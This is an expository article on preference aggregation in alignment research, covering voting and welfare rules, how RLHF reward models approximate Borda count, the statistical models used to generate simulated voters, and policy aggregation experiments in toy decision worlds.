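# Simulated agents and toy environments for studying preference aggregation in alignment research

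## What preference aggregation is and why researchers simulate it

Preference aggregation means combining many people's preferences into one decision, ranking or policy. Social choice theory, the field that studies it, began in eighteenth-century France with Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet, and took its modern form in the 1950s with the economist Kenneth Arrow. AI researchers took up the subject later, when they were training systems on the judgements of large numbers of people who disagree. Getting such a system to act acceptably for a group whose members want different things is called collective alignment. Researchers often try their methods first on simulated agents, which are programs that stand in for people and supply preferences, choices or votes. A toy environment is a simplified world with known rules in which researchers can test a method on these agents.

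Aligning an AI system with one person is largely a matter of estimating her preferences. If she prefers the shorter of two answers on Monday and the longer one on Tuesday, one of the replies was probably a mistake, and asking her more often will show which she prefers. When two people give different replies, both may mean what they say, and further questions only make the disagreement clearer. Someone then has to decide how much each person's preferences count, and the procedure for doing so is called an aggregation rule. A group's preferences can also be inconsistent even when each member's are consistent. If one person ranks A over B over C, a second ranks B over C over A, and a third ranks C over A over B, then two-to-one majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which forms a cycle. Some critics think preferences are the wrong foundation for alignment, but any approach that does build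 on the preferences of several people needs an aggregation rule.

Ordinary training already includes a way of aggregating preferences, whether or not anybody chose it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of turning a raw language model into an assistant, annotators mark the better of two responses. Developers fit a reward model, which gives every response a single score, to the pooled marks and then train the language model towards responses that score highly. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that this treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a shared truth. Where the conflicts are real, fitting the reward model works as a vote. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, call it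 an opaque or flawed kind of aggregation, and want developers to say which people judge the outputs and how their judgements are combined. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, make much the same complaint about learned auctions and ranking models.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most of the customers come from high-income families and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grant less, which can hurt low-income students. If 80% of users lose 1 unit of value from seeing the grant information and 20% gain 10, showing it is worth 1.2 units per user on average, but users still prefer the answer without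 it in four comparisons out of five.

### Four voting rules and nine voters

The input to an aggregation rule is a preference profile, the full list of the members' preferences. For example, in a profile with nine voters and three options, four voters might rank A over B over C, three might rank C over B over A, and two might rank B over C over A.

Under plurality voting, each voter names one favourite and the option with the most votes wins. Here A wins with four votes to C's three and B's two. Instant-runoff voting starts from the same count, but an option needs more than half of the first-choice votes to win. If no option has a majority, the one with the fewest first-choice votes is eliminated, and each of its ballots goes to the voter's next choice. Here B is eliminated, both of its ballots go to C, and C beats A by five to four.

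Borda count uses the whole ranking. With three options, a voter gives two points to her first choice, one to her second and none to her last. B gets 11 points, and A and C get 8 each. Copeland's method ranks options by their record in head-to-head majority contests. B beats A by five to four and C by six to three, so B wins again. An option that beats every other option head to head, as B does, is a Condorcet winner. Not every profile has one, and the circle of three voters above is an example.

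So the same nine ballots can elect any of the three options, and it is hard to call any of the counts a mistake. A has the most first places, but five of the nine voters put it last. Nobody puts B last, though it has the fewest first places. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*, which defines all four rules, says the field's deeper results suggest that no one method is best in every situation.

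Arrow proved the best known of those results. With three or more options, no rule can turn every possible profile into a consistent group ranking while respecting unanimous preferences, ordering any two options solely by how the members order those two, and not simply copying one member. Most practical rules give up the condition about pairs, and a small change to the example shows the effect. Suppose we add a fourth option, A′, a near-copy of A that every voter places directly below A. Each voter still ranks A and B in the same order as before, but the Borda scores are now 17 for A, 16 for B, 13 for C and 8 for A′, so A wins instead of B, while Copeland's method still elects B.

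Allan Gibbard's 1973 theorem, which Mark Satterthwaite also proved, shows that if a voting rule always names a single winner, lets at least three options win and has no dictator, then for some set of rankings a voter can get a result she prefers by misreporting hers. In a fifteen-voter Borda count example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, one voter's second choice is losing to her third by 51 points to 52. By moving her second choice to the top of her ballot and her third to the bottom, she puts her second choice ahead by 52 to 51. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that annotators whose judgments are used to train a reward model have the same kind of incentive to misreport.

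### Welfare rules

Rankings omit how strongly people prefer one outcome to another. A reward function records this by giving each outcome a number for how much an agent values it. The values below are invented but consistent with the rankings of the same nine voters.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the four voters who rank A first | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Each of the three who rank C first | 1 | 4 | 9 |
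| Each of the two who rank B first | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Sum over all nine | 45 | 34 | 43 |
| Lowest value for any voter | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Product over all nine | 10,000 | 129,600 | 186,624 |

The utilitarian rule picks the option with the largest sum, which is A. The egalitarian rule picks the option whose worst-off member does best, which is B. Nash welfare multiplies the values and picks the option with the largest product, which is C. It penalises low values but takes every member's value into account, not only the lowest. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one response gives everybody a value of 2, and another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The two responses have the same sum, but the first has the larger product.

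These rules assume that different people's values can be compared, an assumption voting rules avoid. If all the values of a single C supporter are multiplied by ten, as if she had reported them in a smaller unit, the sums become 54, 70 and 124, and C becomes the utilitarian winner. (The Nash ranking stays the same, since every product grows tenfold, but it does need an agreed zero point.) As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Amartya Sen showed that Arrow's impossibility still holds if welfare is measured numerically but can't be compared between people. Simulations avoid this problem because the researcher writes every agent's values on one scale. Real societies have no such scale, which matters whenever a simulated comparison of welfare rules is applied to actual people.

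### How pooled feedback turns into a Borda count

People are noisy judges even taken one at a time. The usual description of the noise is the Bradley–Terry model, in which an annotator who assigns rewards r(a) and r(b) to two responses prefers a with probability

P(a beats b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))).

The probability of each choice depends only on the gap between the two rewards. With no gap, the two responses are equally likely to win. With a gap of 1, the better response wins about 73% of the time, and with a gap of 2, about 88%. Researchers use the formula to generate imperfect choices from a simulated agent with known rewards. They also use it to estimate rewards from recorded choices, by finding the rewards that make those choices most probable, which is the standard way to fit the reward model in RLHF.

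Using the model backwards, to infer rewards from choices, assumes that one set of rewards lies behind all the choices. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that when the choices come from people who disagree, the inferred rewards rank responses by Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited data and lets each response take whatever reward fits best. At the best fit, a response's predicted win rate, averaged over its possible opponents, equals its actual average win rate among the annotators, which is its Borda score up to a change of scale. Raising a response's reward raises its predicted win rate against every opponent, so a response with a higher Borda score must also have a higher reward. The equality between predicted and actual win rates goes back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, and Siththaranjan and colleagues proved the ranking result for preference learning from people whose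 differences the model does not observe.

Suppose each of the nine voters answers every comparison according to her ranking. B wins 61% of its comparisons on average, A and C win 44% each, and the fitted rewards are 0 for A and C and about 0.45 for B. The reward model predicts an even split between A and C, although C beats A by five to four. Training a language model on this reward with no other restraint would make it answer B every time. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) sets out this consequence formally. (Developers normally add a penalty for straying from the starting model, and B then gains the most relative to its original share.) Yet B has the smallest sum of the three options on the invented values in the table. Borda count favours widely acceptable options, and its critics have long complained that it promotes the bland over the distinctive.

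How developers prepare preference labels can change which voting rule a reward model follows. Many developers first replace several annotators' labels for a pair with the majority's choice, and Halpern and colleagues observe that fitting a reward model to these majority labels produces Copeland's ranking. Fitting it to the raw labels produces the Borda ranking, which can have a different winner. In an example of Condorcet's with 81 voters, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces, option A beats B by 41 to 40 and C by 60 to 21, yet B has 109 Borda points to A's 101. An engineer who used majority labels would end up with A, while a colleague who used the raw labels would end up with B, and both may not realize that they had chosen a voting rule.

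The proof may not fully describe deployed systems, which should be called "Borda-like" at most. The Stanford textbook chapter *Aggregation* warns that annotation pipelines may show some kinds of response more often than others, that different pairs may go to different annotators, and that real preferences may not fit the Bradley–Terry model. An actual reward model also cannot score each response independently, because it uses the same parameters for all of them. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem showing that shared parameters in simple linear reward models can place a response below one that every annotator likes less, which Borda count never does.

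### Why simulate

Comparison data from a real group cannot show how much the group loses when its feedback goes through an aggregation procedure. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons do not, in general, reveal how the options rank by average utility, because quite different utilities can produce the same answers. In a simulation, the researcher writes the agents' preferences herself, so she knows them exactly and can compare the outcome with them.

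Their own synthetic experiment is a compact example of the four parts that every simulation study has. The first is a population model, the assumptions that generate the group's preferences. The options are numbers between 0 and 1, and below 0.8 everybody values an option at its own number. From 0.8 upwards, a hidden coin flip makes an option worth either twice its number or nothing, which can be read as a population split into two equally large camps. The second part is the environment, which consists of the options and the procedure that presents them in pairs. The third is the aggregation rule, here standard reward learning on the pooled answers. The fourth is the measure of success, for which the researchers compared the learned scores with each option's average utility and Borda count.

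Average utility equals the option's number, so it is highest at option 1. The Borda count instead rises to about 0.9 just below option 0.8, drops to 0.45 at 0.8, and recovers only to 0.55 at option 1. The learned scores followed the Borda count closely. A system that maximised them would choose an option just below 0.8, where everyone agrees, and give up about a fifth of the maximum average utility. Whether that is a failure depends on the fourth part of the study. Option 1 leaves half the population with nothing, so an egalitarian measure would count the choice just below 0.8 as a success.

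A run like this takes little time or computing power, so a researcher can repeat it with fresh random draws and learn how often something happens, whereas a proof may establish only that it can happen. She can also bias the coin or move the threshold while keeping everything else fixed, which no one can do with a real electorate. Simulation also avoids harming people. Testing the admissions chatbot on real applicants would mean withholding aid information from students who need it.

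Simulated agents vary in complexity. The simplest is a ranking drawn at random from a statistical culture, which is a probability distribution over preference profiles. A programmed agent acts in a small decision problem or game, following a reward function that the researcher wrote by hand. A virtual player is a neural network trained on records of human play to imitate human players. The newest kind is a language model that answers, votes or argues as a particular citizen, following a written description called a persona. Researchers can assess the fidelity of virtual players and personas, meaning how closely they reproduce the behaviour or answers of the people they represent. Fidelity usually does not apply to random rankings, because they do not represent particular people.

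Even so, the result can depend on the choice of distribution. If every possible profile is equally likely, circular majorities like the one among the three voters above should be common in large electorates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that certain systematic departures from that assumption, even small ones, can make circular majorities much rarer.

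## Artificial voters drawn from probability models

Under the model called impartial culture, every preference profile is equally likely. Each voter's ranking is drawn independently and uniformly at random, so with three options, each of the six possible rankings has a one-in-six chance. This amounts to a society without parties, shared tastes, or popular and unpopular options. Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues (2024), in *Guide to Numerical Experiments on Elections in Computational Social Choice*, call the model highly unrealistic. It still appeared in more than half of the experimental papers they surveyed, partly because it has no parameters to set and is identical in every study that uses it.

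Most other statistical cultures give voters something in common, which in the Mallows model is a central ranking. Each pair of options that a ranking orders differently from the central one multiplies that ranking's probability by a dispersion parameter φ between 0 and 1. If the central ranking is A over B over C and φ is 0.5, 38% of voters are expected to hold exactly that ranking, 19% to hold each of the two rankings that differ from it on one pair, 9.5% to hold each of the two that differ on two pairs, and just under 5% to hold the full reversal. At φ = 0 every voter holds the central ranking, and at φ = 1 the model becomes impartial culture.

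*Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates* (Caizergues, Durand and colleagues, 2025) explains that the Mallows model is common in work on voting as a way to find a hidden truth. The central ranking is the truth, and the dispersion reflects how poorly voters perceive it. This interpretation suits a panel of doctors ranking diagnoses better than a public divided over abortion. Applied to the public, it treats disagreement as error, as standard reward modelling does. Researchers can mix several Mallows models with different centres to represent opposing camps, but few do.

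The dispersion parameter is also easy to misuse. At φ = 0.5, a voter disagrees with the central ranking on about 30% of pairs when there are three options, but on only about 16% when there are ten. Adding options while holding φ fixed therefore makes voters agree more, which an experimenter may not notice. Boehmer and colleagues recommend a rescaled parameter that fixes the expected share of disagreements instead.

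The urn model makes voters resemble one another without assuming a central ranking that they all vary around. The urn starts with one slip for every possible ranking. Each voter in turn draws a slip, copies its ranking and returns it with extra slips bearing the same ranking. The number of extra slips is α times the number of possible rankings. With three options and α = 0.5, the first voter adds three extra slips, which raises the second voter's chance of drawing the same ranking from one in six to four in nine. Large blocs of identical voters form, but chance determines which ranking they share. With α = 0, the model is the same as impartial culture.

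Spatial models, also called Euclidean models, place voters and options at random points, usually in a square or on a line, and each voter ranks the options from nearest to farthest. The researcher chooses the number of dimensions and how the points are spread. The assumption is that people disagree because they hold different positions on a few shared issues, and that everyone agrees on where the options stand.

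A related assumption is that preferences are single-peaked. The options lie in some order along a line, such as from political left to right, and on each side of her favourite, a voter likes options less the farther away they are. This assumption doesn't determine how likely each ranking is. With three options, Left, Centre and Right, four of the six possible rankings are single-peaked, and two of those four put Centre first. One standard method draws the four rankings with equal probability, so about half of the voters put Centre first, and in a large electorate Centre wins a plurality vote almost every time. Another standard method draws each voter's favourite first, with equal chances, and then fills in the rest of the ranking. Each option is then the favourite of about a third of the voters, and Centre wins a plurality vote only about one time in three. Boehmer and colleagues advise using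 both methods.

### What researchers use in practice

Boehmer and colleagues collected 163 papers with election experiments from three large AI conferences, nearly all published between 2010 and 2023. In 130 of them voters ranked the options, and 62% of these used only synthetic voters. Impartial culture appeared in 54.6%, the Mallows model in 28.5%, Euclidean models in 20%, the urn model in 15.3% and single-peaked models in 9.2%. About 16% of the papers used only impartial culture, which Boehmer and colleagues find a bit worrisome. About 14% used only real data, most often from a survey of sushi preferences.

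Researchers often chose models that had little to do with their question. In experiments where a few sources rank many candidates and the aim is to recover the correct order, the Mallows model would be the natural choice, but researchers rarely used it and usually drew the rankings from impartial culture. Papers increasingly use several data sources. Boehmer and colleagues recommend keeping impartial culture as a common baseline and adding real elections, rescaled Mallows models, urn models with little copying, and Euclidean models with more than one or two dimensions. They base this advice partly on maps that place elections with similar structure close together, which let researchers see whether artificial elections fall near real ones.

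### How often majorities go in circles

One of the oldest questions in the field is how often a group has a Condorcet winner, and the answer depends almost entirely on the population model.

Take impartial culture with three options and a very large number of voters. A voter who ranks A first helps it against both rivals, and a voter who ranks it last hurts it against both. Only those who rank it in the middle, a third of the electorate, pull its two contests in opposite directions. The two contests therefore have a correlation of 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. In a large electorate the two margins follow a two-dimensional bell curve, and the chance that A wins both is

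1/4 + arcsin(1/3) / 2π ≈ 30.4%.

B and C have the same chance, and no two options can both be Condorcet winners, so one exists with probability 3 × 30.4%, or 91.2%. Hazła, Mossel and colleagues (2018), in *The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections*, give the same figure in an equivalent formula and trace it to work of the 1950s and 1960s. Roughly 9% of such elections have no Condorcet winner, and this share grows quickly with the number of options. Only about 51% of elections with ten options have a Condorcet winner, and only about a quarter of those with 27 do.

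If preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, there is always a Condorcet winner. When the voters are ordered from left to right by their favourite options, the winner is the middle voter's favourite. She and everyone to her left prefer it to any option further to the right, and together they are a majority. The same argument applies to any option further to the left. The economist Duncan Black published this result in 1948, and *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) gives a proof. With an even number of voters, the favourite of either middle voter can tie with another option but cannot lose to one.

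| How the voters are generated (three options, large electorate) | Elections with no Condorcet winner |
|---|---|
| Single-peaked preferences, odd number of voters | none |
| Mallows model with φ below 1 | share tends to zero |
| Impartial anonymous culture | 6.25% |
| Impartial culture | 8.8% |
| Impartial culture, counting only elections where every pair is nearly tied | 25% |
| Each voter equally likely to hold one of the three rankings in a cycle | share tends to 100% |

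In the Mallows example above, each voter has a two-in-three chance of preferring A to B and an even better chance of preferring A to C, so a large electorate is almost certain to make A the Condorcet winner. Caizergues and colleagues call this limit trivial and study how fast elections approach it. Impartial anonymous culture is the urn model with a single extra slip after each draw, and its figure comes from *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis* (2012). The result for near-ties is from Hazła and colleagues. *On the probability of a Condorcet winner among a large number of alternatives* (Sauermann, 2022) proves in general that other distributions can make a Condorcet winner much less likely than impartial culture, which some authors had taken for the worst case. The last row is an artificial example of this.

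Which row applies to an AI system depends on what people are choosing between. Answer length is a single number, and preferences over it are probably close to single-peaked. Answers that differ in tone, politics and caution vary in several dimensions. Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022) note in *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* that spatial preferences in two or more dimensions can still produce cycles. They also cite several empirical studies suggesting that cycles are rare in real elections, so a simulation based on impartial culture probably exaggerates how often they occur there. But candidates for office are a small and heavily filtered set of options, and evidence about them may not apply to a choice among ten machine-written paragraphs.

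### Juries from three centuries

In all of these models, the options are bare labels and the voters have no reasons for their rankings. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) instead uses simulated voters who hold moral values and vote on written answers to moral questions. The aim is to avoid value lock-in, in which an AI system keeps applying the values of the year it was trained after society's values have changed. Because retraining is expensive, Freedman proposes fitting a small reward model to each of many people and letting a jury of these models vote on the system's candidate answers. As values change, developers would add newly fitted jurors without changing the rest of the system. Preference data from the future doesn't exist, so the test used imaginary people from the past.

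The method begins with six moral dimensions from a psychological questionnaire: care, equality, proportionality (reward according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity. The language model Claude Opus 5 wrote the answers, and two fresh copies of it rated each answer on each dimension from −2 to 2. The two sets of ratings matched exactly 93% of the time, but this is weaker evidence of reliability than agreement between different models would be.

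Freedman then specified by hand what people in each century cared about. Each cohort has two camps, and each member's weights on the six dimensions vary around their camp's average. The 16th-century cohort is 75% traditionalist and 25% reformist, the 20th-century cohort is 50% traditionalist and 50% liberal, and the 21st-century cohort is 70% progressive and 30% conservative. A juror's reward for an answer is the sum, over the six dimensions, of her weight times the answer's rating. Here are the average weights of two camps and the ratings of two answers to the question of whether women should have the same legal and political rights as men.

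| | Care | Equality | Proportionality | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights: 16th-century traditionalist | 0.5 | −1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Weights: 21st-century progressive | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| Ratings: "yes, without conditions" | 2 | 2 | −1.5 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Ratings: "no, by divine order" | 0 | −2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The average traditionalist gives the "no" a reward of 7.2 and the "yes" −4.0, while the average progressive gives the "yes" 5.1 and the "no" −3.6. The "no" won the vote of the all-16th-century jury and the "yes" won that of the all-21st-century jury. Given these rewards, it is hard to see how else the votes could have gone. Freedman notes that the winner in a homogeneous cohort "largely follows by construction", because the profiles do not come from historical data.

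Each simulated person compared 20 pairs of answers to other questions, on subjects such as blasphemy and divorce, and made random mistakes according to the Bradley–Terry model. Freedman estimated each person's six weights from those 20 choices alone, then checked how often the estimated rewards put two answers in the same order as the true rewards. This agreement was 0.91 for the 16th-century cohort, 0.86 for the 20th and 0.90 for the 21st. With ten answers to a question there are 45 pairs, so an agreement of 0.86 means about six are in the wrong order. These results are good for so few comparisons, but the simulated people chose according to exactly the formula and six dimensions that the fitting procedure assumed. Real people would be harder to fit because they may care about things outside those dimensions.

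Each jury had 30 members, either all from one century or ten from each of three centuries, and ranked ten answers to each of three questions, on women's rights, marriage and witchcraft. Freedman drew each type of jury 200 times, with new members each time, and recorded which answer won most often under plurality, Borda count, instant-runoff voting and Copeland's method. All four rules had the same most frequent winner in 7 of 9 cases for single-century juries and in 1 of 3 for mixed juries. On women's rights, the mixed jury usually chose a flat "no" under plurality and instant-runoff voting. Under Borda count and Copeland's method, it usually chose an answer that would extend the vote to women in orderly steps because of their work in the war.

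Freedman suggests that the voting rule may matter more when the jurors are more diverse, but some of the same results don't fit this. Jurors from the 20th century agreed with one another hardly more than the mixed jurors did (the average correlation between two jurors' rankings was 0.08 or 0.09, against 0.01 to 0.06), yet the four rules gave the same result on all three of their questions. The rules differed for only two single-century juries, both from the 21st century, where the correlations were higher, at 0.40 and 0.49. On the women's rights question, the weights put the answer about war work first for the average 20th-century liberal and tied for second for the average traditionalist, so almost any rule will choose it. Whether the rules give different results seems to depend on whether the list of answers includes a good compromise, as well as on how divided the jurors are.

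Freedman says the experiment, which covers twelve combinations of jury and question, is enough to illustrate how the pipeline behaves but not to draw general conclusions about when and how much the voting rule matters. Freedman adds that psychologists have validated the six dimensions across present-day populations but not across time. Freedman plans to base later simulations on historical polls or survey archives.

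### How far a jury can lag behind

Freedman also proves a limit on how far a jury's values can drift from those of the population. Suppose developers recruit N new jurors in every period and keep those from the last ω periods. A ranking depends only on the relative sizes of a juror's weights, so the proof represents each person by the direction of her weights, as a point on a sphere. The distance between two groups is the least average distance that one would have to move the points of one group to turn it into the other. If the population moves by at most δ per period, then

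distance from jury to population ≤ estimation error + sampling error + (ω − 1)δ/2.

Estimation error is the average gap between jurors' true directions and the directions fitted from their comparisons. Sampling error arises because a limited number of jurors never exactly matches the population they come from. The last term, staleness, measures how far the population has moved since the jurors were recruited. The population moves by at most jδ in j periods, and j averages (ω − 1)/2 over the window, so staleness is at most (ω − 1)δ/2. If developers keep jurors from five periods, this bound is 2δ.

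A longer window reduces sampling error by including more jurors, but the added jurors are staler, so an intermediate length is best. With six dimensions, halving the known bound on sampling error takes more than 30 times as many jurors.

The bound has two gaps. It measures people only along the reward dimensions fixed at the start, so if a society comes to care about something those dimensions leave out, the jury could miss the change entirely while the bound stays small. It also limits the distance between two sets of values but not the chance that the jury elects a different answer than the population would have, and in a close vote a small distance can change the winner. The jury experiment did not test the bound, since it drew jurors at random from whole centuries rather than from a moving window.

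### Scoring conflict without a vote

A simulation can also measure how much a group disagrees without making a choice for it. *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) defines a group's misalignment on a subject as the probability that two different members picked at random hold incompatible goals. The members can be people, AI systems or both. If all the goals exclude one another, misalignment is the share of pairs whose members want different things. In a group of nine where four want A, three want C and two want B, 26 of the 36 pairs disagree, so misalignment is 0.72.

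When goals are partly compatible, each pair of members is weighted by the probability that their goals conflict. To cover several subjects, Kierans and colleagues multiply each pair's conflict by the geometric mean of how much the two members care about the subject, on a scale from 0 to 1, and then average over the subjects. The basic version assumes that each member has at most one goal per subject and that a member with no goal on a subject conflicts with no one about it.

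Five sets of simulations with up to 1,000 agents varied the number of subjects, the number of goals, the weights, the sizes of the camps and the strength of the conflicts. With k mutually exclusive goals assigned at random, the score settled near (k − 1)/k as the group grew, which is 0.5 for two goals and 0.75 for four. Adding more subjects of the same kind did not change the score, and scores peaked when the camps were equal in size. All of this follows from the definition, since two random agents share one of k equally common goals with probability 1/k. The simulations check that the score behaves sensibly, but they provide no evidence about how much conflict any real group has.

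The two case studies help show what the score leaves out. In one, a shopper, a retailer and its recommendation system have a misalignment of 0.09 over groceries and 0.42 over household goods, where the system tempts the shopper into impulse purchases. These numbers match intuition, but the researchers chose the weights and conflicts themselves. The other case puts pedestrians and self-driving cars in conflict over eight kinds of traffic event. Pedestrians care intensely about not being hit and very little about the other seven. Even when cars and pedestrians are equal in number and completely in conflict, the formula gives about 0.35 for collisions with pedestrians and only about 0.11 overall, because the average gives a collision the same weight as a missed stop sign.

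Small minorities also have little effect on the score. If 90% of a group wants one thing, 10% wants the opposite, and everyone cares equally, the misalignment is about 0.18, compared with 0.5 for an even split. The score is the same whichever side gets its way. Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not address whether an outcome is good or bad for an agent, and they leave open how to learn the agents' goals.

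## Small decision worlds with programmed preferences

Unlike an election, which picks one option from a short list, a system that inspects warehouses or dispatches buses makes a long series of choices, each of which affects what it can do next. The standard model of such a problem is a Markov decision process. It consists of the states the world can be in, the available actions, and the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the world reached that state. A policy specifies the action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each action. Its return is the total or average reward it earns over time.

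Researchers study aggregation by giving one such world several reward functions, one for each simulated agent. Usually a single system acts for all the agents, which differ only in how they value what it does. Compromising at every step can serve them badly. If a robot needs two steps north to deliver one person's parcel and two steps south to deliver another's, alternating between north and south delivers neither. The options to compare are therefore whole policies, and there are far too many to rank one by one. A small world with 243 states and six actions has about 10¹⁸⁹ deterministic policies.

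### Adding up rewards

If we combine agents' preferences in the obvious way, by finding the best policy for the sum of their reward functions, the result can depend on how each agent's rewards are scaled. Suppose one agent values action X at 3 and Y at 0, and another values X at 0 and Y at 2. X has the larger sum, 3 against 2. If we double the second agent's rewards, Y wins by 4 to 3, although each agent still has the same favourite. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, explain why this matters for systems that learn what people want by watching them. Multiplying a person's rewards by a positive number, or adding a constant to all of them, never changes which policy is best for her, so her behaviour cannot reveal the scale of her rewards.

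Other welfare rules have related problems. Suppose the system can choose X with some probability and Y otherwise. With the original rewards, the egalitarian rule chooses X 40% of the time, which gives each agent 1.2 on average. After the second agent's rewards are doubled, it chooses X 57% of the time, so that agent gets its preferred outcome less often. The Nash welfare rule chooses X half the time in both cases, but adding 1 to both of the second agent's original rewards raises this to 75%.

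Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Welfarist Control Design*, match each rule to the comparisons between people that a designer is able to make.

| What the designer can compare across people | Rule that fits |
|---|---|
| Who is worse off, but not by how much | Egalitarian |
| Gains and losses, but not who is worse off | Utilitarian |
| Both | Average, adjusted for inequality |
| Neither | Nash welfare, measured from an agreed worst case |

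These pairings rest on conditions like Arrow's, and Sen showed that in the last row only rules that copy a single person meet them all. Nash welfare avoids this by giving up the condition about pairs, since its ranking of two outcomes also depends on a third, the agreed worst case. If the worst case in the example is that the system does nothing, which is worth 0 to both agents, then adding 1 to all the second agent's rewards also raises its worst case to 1, so Nash welfare still leads to X half the time.

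Another common remedy is to rescale each person's values so that the gap between her best and worst outcomes is 1. This also lets a third outcome affect the choice between two others. In an example from Hall and colleagues, outcome x costs two people 2 and 4, outcome y costs them 4 and 2, and outcome z costs each of them 3. After rescaling, x and y tie. If z instead costs them 1 and 8, x wins, even though the original costs of x and y are the same as before.

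There is also more than one way to rescale. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) describes each stakeholder's priorities as a list of weights, scales each list so that its squares sum to 1, and averages the lists. If one stakeholder cares only about the first of two criteria and another cares about both equally, the average gives the first criterion 2.4 times the weight of the second. Scaling each list so that its weights sum to 1, an alternative the paper mentions, would give the first criterion 3 times the weight of the second.

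### Ranking policies by volume

Alamdari and colleagues avoid scales by measuring the share of all possible policies that an agent likes less than a given one. To do this, they describe each policy by how often it leads to each combination of state and action. In the example with X and Y, the share of time spent on X is enough to describe a policy, so the possible policies form a line from 0 to 1. A larger world requires one number for each combination of state and action. The achievable lists of numbers form a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, called the occupancy polytope, and each point in it represents a policy.

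An agent's return is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the corresponding reward. The policies with a lower return than a given policy therefore all lie on one side of a flat cut through the solid. The given policy's rank for that agent is the share of the volume on that side. Doubling the agent's rewards does not move the cut, so the rank stays the same.

Voting rules then carry over naturally to policies. Borda count selects the policy with the largest sum of ranks. Under 90% approval, an agent approves a policy if it is at least as good as 90% of all policies, and the policy with the most approvals wins. Alamdari and colleagues also adapt a newer idea, quantile fairness. A policy is q-quantile fair if every agent likes it at least as much as a share q of all policies, and the max-quantile rule selects the policy with the highest possible q.

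They prove that q can always be at least 1/e, or about 37%, however many agents there are and whatever they want. The proof uses Branko Grünbaum's 1960 theorem, by which any flat cut through the solid's centre of gravity leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side. Every agent therefore likes the policy at the centre at least as much as about 37% of the others. No higher guarantee is possible in general, because in a world with one state and as many agents as actions, where each agent wants a different action, the best achievable q approaches 1/e as the number of actions grows. However, the central policy is the same whatever the agents want, and there may be a policy that all of them rank far higher. The max-quantile rule searches for such a policy by testing higher and lower values of q.

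The rule's choice doesn't depend on how many agents prefer each option. If one agent prefers Y, it chooses X half the time whether one agent or 99 agents prefer X. Borda count would choose X every time in the 99-to-1 case. Alamdari and colleagues also discuss the proportional veto core, a standard under which a group with a given share of the agents can veto about that share of the policies. In the 99-to-1 case, this standard would require choosing X about 99% of the time.

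Measuring by volume also makes the result depend on how the programmer lists the actions. If Y is split into two versions that both agents regard as identical, more policies mostly do Y, and the max-quantile rule chooses X only 29% of the time. Adding a near-copy of an option had a similar effect on Borda count in the nine-voter election. Two engineers who list different actions for the same task could therefore reach different compromises for the same people.

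### Five warehouses

The test world for these rules has five warehouses, each in a normal, risky or incident state, which gives 3⁵ = 243 combinations. At each step the system can inspect one warehouse, which returns it to normal, or do nothing. An uninspected warehouse can go from normal to risky or from risky to incident, with probabilities drawn between 0.5 and 0.8. Each agent cares about certain warehouses and receives a penalty when one of them has an incident and the system is not inspecting it. Alamdari and colleagues multiplied each agent's penalties by a random factor. With ten agents, the factor could be anything from 0.25 to 10, so the scaling alone could make one agent's penalties 40 times as large as another's.

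They estimated the ranks from 500,000 random policies and averaged the results over ten randomly generated versions of the world. To compare agents, they rescaled each agent's return to run from 0 for its worst possible policy to 1 for its best. The Gini index measures inequality in these returns, where 0 means all agents do equally well. Nash welfare here is the geometric mean of the returns, and higher is better.

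| Rule | Gini, 5 agents with one warehouse each | Nash welfare, same 5 agents | Gini, 10 agents with random warehouses | Nash welfare, same 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.439 | 0.050 | 0.202 | 0.574 |
| Egalitarian | 0.286 | 0.221 | 0.213 | 0.466 |
| 80% approval | 0.123 | 0.519 | 0.135 | 0.674 |
| 90% approval | 0.079 | 0.529 | 0.126 | 0.675 |
| Borda count | 0.023 | 0.536 | 0.103 | 0.680 |
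| Max-quantile | 0.019 | 0.536 | 0.063 | 0.647 |

With five agents, Borda count and max-quantile gave each agent slightly more than half of the most it could get. The utilitarian rule gave one agent almost nothing, which explains its very low Nash welfare. The egalitarian rule did little better. Since the rewards are penalties, the agent with the largest multiplier tends to look worst off, so the rule tends to prioritize that agent.

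Max-quantile gave the most equal returns in both settings, but with ten agents it had lower Nash welfare than Borda count and both approval rules. The standard errors are 0.023 for max-quantile and 0.026 for Borda count, so the gap of 0.033 between them could be due to chance. Even so, the lower Nash welfare is a reason to report a second measure beside the Gini index. Hall and colleagues show that an outcome can rank better on the Gini index even when it is worse for everybody. For example, costs of 3 and 3 rank above costs of 1 and 2 because they are equal.

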